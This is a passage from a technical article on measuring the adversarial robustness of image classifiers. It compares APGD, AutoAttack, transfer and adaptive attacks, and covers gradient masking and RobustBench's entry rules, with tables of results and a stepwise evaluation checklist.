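| APGD, cross-entropy, one run | 61.74% | 51.72% | 45.90% |
| APGD, cross-entropy, five restarts | 61.47% | 51.52% | 45.60% |
| APGD, logit-based loss, five restarts | 60.64% | 52.65% | 46.64% |
| APGD, logit-based loss, nine target classes | 59.54% | 49.32% | 43.22% |
| Full AutoAttack | 59.53% | 49.25% | 43.21% |

With the loss and the number of restarts held fixed, replacing PGD with APGD lowers accuracy by 0.3 to 0.4 points. Replacing cross-entropy with the logit-based loss lowers accuracy by 0.8 points on Carmon2019 but raises it by about 1.1 points on the other two networks. Accuracy falls most, by a further 1.1 to 3.4 points, when the attack targets each wrong class separately. Adding FAB and Square Attack then fools the networks on at most seven more images in 10,000.

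An untargeted loss pushes the image towards whichever wrong classes are currently strongest. A run that starts towards one class can stay on that path even when a different class was within reach. Nine separate runs cover every wrong class. They also use more computation, but extra runs alone do not explain the gain, because going from one run to five with cross-entropy lowers accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.3 points. Even that improvement is larger than the log rule's lead over APGD on each of the three networks.

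There is no such breakdown for Wang2020 itself, but Ma and colleagues tested another network trained with the same method, MART, which gives extra weight to misclassified images during training. Its accuracy was 55.84% under PGD with cross-entropy, 52.90% under APGD with the logit-based loss, and 50.95% when APGD also targeted each class. This fall of 4.9 points is close to the gap on Wang2020. More than half of it appeared before any targeting, unlike on Engstrom2019 and Wong2020Fast, so cross-entropy seems to be a poorer guide to robustness on networks trained this way.

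A five-point error is still far from complete masking, since cross-entropy attacks find most of the adversarial inputs on Wang2020. No published result combines the log rule with the targeted loss. An attacker could do so because the rule accepts any gradient, and the table suggests that most of the improvement would come from the loss.

### "The rule beats PGD, so it is a better optimiser"

A rule can beat PGD on a defended network because it increases the loss more efficiently, or because its long steps happen to escape a region where the gradient is misleading. Croce and Hein's step-size comparison includes a clear example of the second case. The next table shows accuracy under cross-entropy attacks with five restarts. Feature Scattering is a defence that creates training examples by perturbing the network's internal features.

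| Attack | Feature Scattering | Carmon2019 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, step of 2 levels | 66.79% | 61.86% |
| PGD, step of 16 levels | 57.31% | 63.15% |
| APGD | 62.03% | 61.47% |

The crude 16-level step beats the other two rules by 9.5 and 4.7 points on Feature Scattering, but it is the worst of the three on Carmon2019. Someone who tested only on Feature Scattering would conclude that PGD should take very large steps. The targeted logit-based attack reduces Feature Scattering's accuracy to 37.29%, so none of the three rules gives a figure close to its true robustness.

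This objection matters for the log rule because its first steps are also very long. But 16-level PGD steps were the worst choice on Carmon2019, Engstrom2019 and Wong2020Fast. If the log rule had beaten PGD by jumping out of misleading regions, long PGD steps should have helped somewhat too. The log rule's lead therefore probably reflects better optimisation of the cross-entropy loss, at least on these three networks.

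The log rule's lead over PGD depends on how well the evaluator tuned PGD. In the test by Wang and colleagues, the log rule led PGD by 52, 56 and 50 images on Carmon2019, Engstrom2019 and Wong2020Fast. Against Croce and Hein's PGD, with two-level steps and five restarts, its lead falls to 21, 22 and 12 images. APGD with five restarts beats the log rule by 16 to 21 images. The log rule had only one run, so this comparison favours the other two. But an evaluator who has enough compute for five runs would gain more from restarting APGD than from switching to the log rule.

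The case for a new optimiser is stronger if the paper also reports the loss it reaches. A rule that reaches a higher loss with the same number of gradient computations has solved the attacker's optimisation problem better, even if few images change class. The rule should also still outperform the others when the loss function changes. Croce and colleagues recommend testing new attacks on many networks, because researchers have used a few standard ones so often that attacks may have overfitted to them. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, the two best attacks on record differed by only 0.03 points.

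### "The rule fails, so the model is robust"

If a rule works on nine defended networks and fails on a tenth, the tenth may lack the useful gradients that the other nine provided. The failure alone doesn't show that the tenth is unusually robust.

Croce and Hein's results give an idea of how often this kind of mistake occurs. They ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one. The published figures were too high by more than ten points for 13 networks and by more than 30 points for eight, even though most of the original evaluations had included some form of gradient attack.

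Individual attacks within AutoAttack can help locate the failure. The table shows the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 defences under each attack. Atzmon and colleagues' defence is the one whose cross-entropy gradients vanish. K-winners-take-all keeps only the largest activations in each layer, which makes the network's output jump as the image changes.

| Attack | Carmon2019 | Atzmon and colleagues | Feature Scattering | k-winners-take-all |
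|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 61.74% | 79.67% | 64.42% | 39.99% |
| APGD, targeted logit-based loss | 59.54% | 41.16% | 37.29% | 32.34% |
| FAB | 60.12% | 40.73% | 38.48% | 79.28% |
| Square Attack | 66.63% | 47.99% | 59.12% | 20.44% |
| Full AutoAttack | 59.53% | 40.22% | 36.64% | 18.50% |

On Carmon2019, three gradient attacks with different objectives give similar results and all beat Square Attack, as expected if the gradients are informative. On the next two defences, Square Attack beats cross-entropy but the targeted loss beats Square Attack, so the attacker can fix the problem by changing the loss. On k-winners-take-all, Square Attack beats every gradient attack, and FAB fails completely, leaving accuracy at 79.28%, the same as on clean images. The network's gradients are unreliable whichever loss the attacker chooses.

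Every empirical robustness figure rests on failed attacks, so rejecting failure as evidence would leave nothing to measure. How much a failure counts should depend on how likely the attack was to succeed if adversarial inputs existed. A log rule with cross-entropy loss would probably have failed on Atzmon and colleagues' network however many adversarial inputs it had, so its failure there would be almost no evidence of robustness. When a targeted loss, FAB and a gradient-free search all fail on the same image, a shared cause other than robustness is less likely, so the evidence is much better. Even then, only a mathematical certificate can rule out an adversarial input.

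### "Transferred examples succeed where direct attack fails, so the defence masks its gradients"

If an image perturbed using a surrogate's gradients stays within the budget and fools the target, an adversarial input exists. A direct attack that failed on the same original image with the same budget missed it. The comparison must exclude images that the target misclassified before any attack, and a randomised target must misclassify the perturbed image repeatedly, since a single error could be chance.

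This fact does not establish why the direct attack missed. The attack may have used too few steps or the wrong loss. Even a good gradient attack can miss a few images on a robust network.

An attack that uses no gradients can beat gradient attacks even on a robust network, as happened in one of Croce and Hein's tests on handwritten digits. The network's designers trained it so that they could prove a lower bound on its accuracy under attack, which is 93.32% when each pixel can change by up to 0.3 of its range. APGD with cross-entropy reduced accuracy to 95.32% and the targeted version to 94.88%. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 93.97%, which is 1.35 and 0.91 points lower. But the true robust accuracy lies between the proven 93.32% and the 93.96% that AutoAttack found, so the network is robust and the gradient attacks only slightly overestimated its accuracy.

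The size of the difference therefore matters, as does whether a better direct attack removes it. Croce and colleagues have AutoAttack print a warning when Square Attack, which is gradient-free, lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks. The warning is a reason to test further and does not establish masking. The k-winners-take-all defense triggered it, and when they ran Square Attack with 30 random restarts instead of one, accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. The paper that introduced the defense had reported 52.4%.

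When transferred examples fool a defended model more often than a direct attack does, the evaluator can change the direct attack and see whether it reaches the same success rate. If it does so after more steps, the original attack was too weak. If it does so only with a different loss, the original loss kept the attack from finding adversarial inputs. If no gradient attack reaches that rate, masking is the best explanation.

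The reverse inference is much less safe, because when transferred examples do no better than a direct attack, both may have failed.

### What RobustBench's entry rules exclude

RobustBench turns away three kinds of defence, and Croce and colleagues give a separate reason for each.

- A defence that rounds its inputs can have zero gradients. An attacker then needs a gradient-free method, which is usually weaker, or a hand-made substitute for the derivative, which is hard to standardise.
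- A randomised defence gives noisy gradients and can change its answer from one run to the next, so even the meaning of robust accuracy changes.
- A defence that solves an optimisation problem for every image makes gradients very expensive or difficult to compute.

They argue that, without guarantees, such defences often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. The rules exclude defences that a standard test would probably overrate, but they don't guarantee that the remaining entries are robust, because a network can learn gradients that are non-zero and deterministic but still misleading. The k-winners-take-all network satisfied all three rules, as did Feature Scattering, whose robust accuracy was 60.6% in its original paper but 36.64% under AutoAttack.

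The entry rules, together with AutoAttack's results, make severe masking unlikely on the networks in the nine-model comparison. In their 2021 paper, Croce and colleagues reported that k-winners-take-all was the only leaderboard entry with a warning. The rules also make the comparison an easy test of whether an update rule carries over, since every network in it belongs to a class that Croce and colleagues chose because gradient attacks work there.

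### Attacks adapted to the defence

An adaptive attack uses knowledge of how a particular defence works. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) automates part of designing one. It first searches for a version of the network with better gradients, by removing layers or by giving a non-differentiable layer a smooth substitute derivative. It then searches over loss functions, attack algorithms and their settings. It tries 64 candidates on 100 images, keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of images and repeats until one attack remains. A second and then a third search run on the images that survived the earlier attacks.

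On ten of the 24 defences, the search lowered robust accuracy by 3.0 to 50.8 points more than AutoAttack did. On the other 14, it gave similar results, typically in half the time. Those 14 include four of the nine networks from the log-rule test: Carmon2019, Wu2020, Sehwag2020 and a Gowal2020 network. On those four, the two methods differed by at most 0.03 points, less than the variation between repeated searches.

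That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the attacks the search found on these networks were variants of APGD and could miss the same adversarial examples. Still, the search could also choose Square Attack and FAB, and neither gave a large improvement. Together with AutoAttack's results, this makes a large hidden weakness in the four networks unlikely.

The paper also wrapped existing networks in further defences, which makes it possible to measure directly what each wrapper adds. One wrapper combined JPEG compression with a layer that distorts the network's output. The other rotated each image by a random angle. The next table gives robust accuracy with a budget of 8/255. In it, JEM is a classifier that also models how likely each image is.

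| Network | AutoAttack | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|
| Wu2020 alone | 60.04% | 60.01% |
| Wu2020 with JPEG and distorted output | 60.72% | 60.04% |
| Wu2020 with random rotation | 49.53% | 41.99% |
| JEM alone | 5.15% | 5.16% |
| JEM with JPEG and distorted output | 15.27% | 5.24% |
| JEM with random rotation | 22.29% | 13.45% |

The JPEG wrapper appeared to triple JEM's robustness under AutoAttack, but almost all of that gain disappeared under the adaptive attack. The wrapper added no measurable robustness to Wu2020, so the adversarially trained network supplied all of the protection. Random rotation made Wu2020 less robust. JEM kept about eight points of its apparent gain from rotation, though a stronger attack might remove those too.

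Automated searches can also stop too early. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, an adversarially trained version of k-winners-take-all had 64.91% accuracy under AutoAttack and 63.56% after the standard search. When the search allowed attacks to run for up to 30 seconds per image, accuracy fell to 17.70%. The two earlier, seemingly independent results agreed closely, but both overestimated the model's robustness by more than 45 percentage points.

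### The defences used in example-transfer tests

Papers on log rescaling and similar rules often test their adversarial images on defences that RobustBench would exclude, most of which have failed under direct attack. Tao and colleagues still used several of these defences in 2026.

| Defence | How it works | Result of direct attack or proof |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble-trained Inception networks | Train partly on examples made with other networks | Not robust to iterative white-box attacks |
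| HGD | Trains a denoiser to remove adversarial changes | Accuracy reduced to 0% |
| JPEG compression | Compresses the image before classification | Broken with a substitute derivative |
| Bit reduction | Rounds colour values to fewer levels | Broken with a substitute derivative |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | Accuracy reduced to 0% by averaging gradients |
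| Randomised smoothing | Takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the image | Proven robust within a small l2 budget |

Ensemble training was meant to stop transferred examples, and it does make them less effective, but Tramèr and colleagues themselves reported its weakness. Anish Athalye and Nicholas Carlini broke HGD in a 2018 paper. With David Wagner, they also broke JPEG compression, bit reduction and random resizing in their study of obfuscated gradients the same year.

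A failed transfer can make a weak defence look robust. Tao and colleagues' images, made on ResNet-50, fooled HGD only 16% to 17% of the time. Those results alone would place HGD among the better defences, but an attacker with access to its gradients can defeat it almost completely.

Randomised smoothing is different because it has a proof. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues published the standard version in 2019. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image and returns the most common prediction. If the network chooses that class with probability at least p under the noise, no change with a Euclidean length below

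R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. In practice, the defender estimates p from samples, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence.

However, the guarantee does not cover the budgets used in transfer tests. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and changing each by ε gives a Euclidean length of 388ε. If every value changes by the same amount, the proof therefore applies only when that amount is less than about 0.003, or three quarters of a level. Tao and colleagues allowed 16 levels. Whether or not a transferred example fools a smoothed network at that budget, the result neither contradicts the proof nor extends it.

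The experiments are still valid measurements of example transfer despite these weaknesses, since masking in the target does not affect the surrogate's gradients. But success on such targets is not evidence that a log rule can defeat robust models. The adversarially trained targets provide better evidence on that question, and log rescaling and the other magnitude-based rules gained little against them.

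### Six checks in order

An evaluator can start with tests that take little effort and move to those that require more knowledge of the defence. Two hypothetical CIFAR-10 defences, A and B, each classify 88% of clean images correctly and 64% after 100 steps of the log rule with a budget of 8/255. The table shows their accuracy after each further test.

| Test | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
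| 1. Log rule with 1,000 steps and ten restarts | 63.4% | 63.6% |
| 2. Log rule with a budget of 128/255 | 47.0% | 0.0% |
| 3. APGD with a targeted logit-based loss | 52.0% | 61.5% |
| 4. Gradient-free attack | 38.0% | 69.0% |
| 5. Examples from a surrogate model | 45.0% | 76.0% |
| 6. Attack adapted to the defence | 6.0% | 61.3% |

A large fall in accuracy after adding more steps and restarts would mean that the original attack was too short or had an unlucky starting point. Neither defence shows such a fall, but this only means that the log rule has converged, possibly to the wrong place, so the test cannot yet distinguish A from B.

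Accuracy should fall as the budget grows. At 128/255, the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A deterministic classifier gives all of these images one label, which is correct for only 10% of CIFAR-10's evenly divided test set. A's 47% therefore cannot be its true robust accuracy at this budget, so the attack must be missing adversarial inputs. The result does not show how many it missed at 8/255. B passes this test, which makes an optimiser failure less likely but does not prove that B is robust at 8/255.

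With a different loss function, A's accuracy falls 11.4 points from the first test, so the attack using cross-entropy was missing adversarial inputs. B's accuracy falls 2.1 points, similar to the drop for most of the nine networks in the log-rule test. If the new loss had given a higher accuracy on both, the evaluator would keep the earlier figures, since the lowest valid result is always the best estimate of robust accuracy.

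Gradient-free attacks are normally weaker than gradient attacks with full access, as they are on B. On A, the gradient-free attack beats the best gradient attack by 14 points. This suggests that changing the loss has not fixed A's gradients, and masking is now the most likely explanation.

**Transfer from a surrogate.** The evaluator trains an ordinary network on the same data and tries its adversarial examples on both defences. They reduce A's accuracy to 45%, lower than the 52% under direct gradient attack, which further confirms that A masks its gradients. They have little effect on B, which is consistent with robustness but only weak evidence for it, because the surrogate may be a poor match for B.

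The evaluator reads A's code and finds that it rounds each colour value to one of eight levels, with an inaccurate derivative for the rounding step. An adapted attack that treats this derivative as 1 reduces A's accuracy to 6%, so at least 58 points of the original 64% were false. The evaluator finds no such component in B, and attacks designed around B's training loss lower its accuracy by only 0.2 points.

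The evaluator should then count an image as broken if any valid attack at 8/255 broke it, leaving out the results at 128/255. This could put A below 6% and B slightly below 61.3%. B's final figure is still an upper bound, but B has been fairly tested against several different kinds of attack.

### Evaluation practice in 2025 and 2026

AutoAttack and RobustBench remain the usual standard. In 2025, *GreedyPixel* and Yu and colleagues' work on rounding errors used AutoAttack as a benchmark. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) evaluates a new defence through RobustBench and reruns the original networks under the same attack settings, so that the results are comparable.

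The leaderboard is ageing, as the 98 CIFAR-10 networks that Bunzel examined in 2026 all date from 2024 or earlier. The leaderboard also had 38 networks for CIFAR-100 and 30 for ImageNet under a per-pixel budget. The nine networks in the log-rule test are older still, from 2019 and 2020. In the table that Croce and colleagues distribute with their software, the strongest of the nine ranks 13th, at 65.87%, and the top network reaches 73.71%.

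That table also gives a reason not to rely on AutoAttack alone. It lists a robust accuracy of 73.10% for MeanSparse, a method that filters small variations out of a network's internal signals. Bunzel reports 75.28% under AutoAttack for what is probably the same network, since both have a clean accuracy of 93.6%. The most likely reason for the difference is that RobustBench replaced the AutoAttack result after someone found a stronger attack. If so, AutoAttack, the standard test, overstated the robustness of a leading defence by about as much as the log rule does for most of the nine.

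Newer tools try to detect such problems before a full evaluation. *Auto-ART* (2026) includes an automated masking test based on how much the linearised loss could still rise when an attack stops. For a change δ and gradient g, the standard measure is

ε‖g‖₁ − Σ gᵢδᵢ.

The test's measure is zero when every pixel with a non-zero gradient has already moved as far as the budget allows in the right direction, but it is also zero when the gradient itself is zero. The test flagged 11 of 12 configurations known to mask gradients, but with so few cases, its true detection rate could be as low as 64%. A clean result therefore cannot replace a gradient-free or adapted attack.
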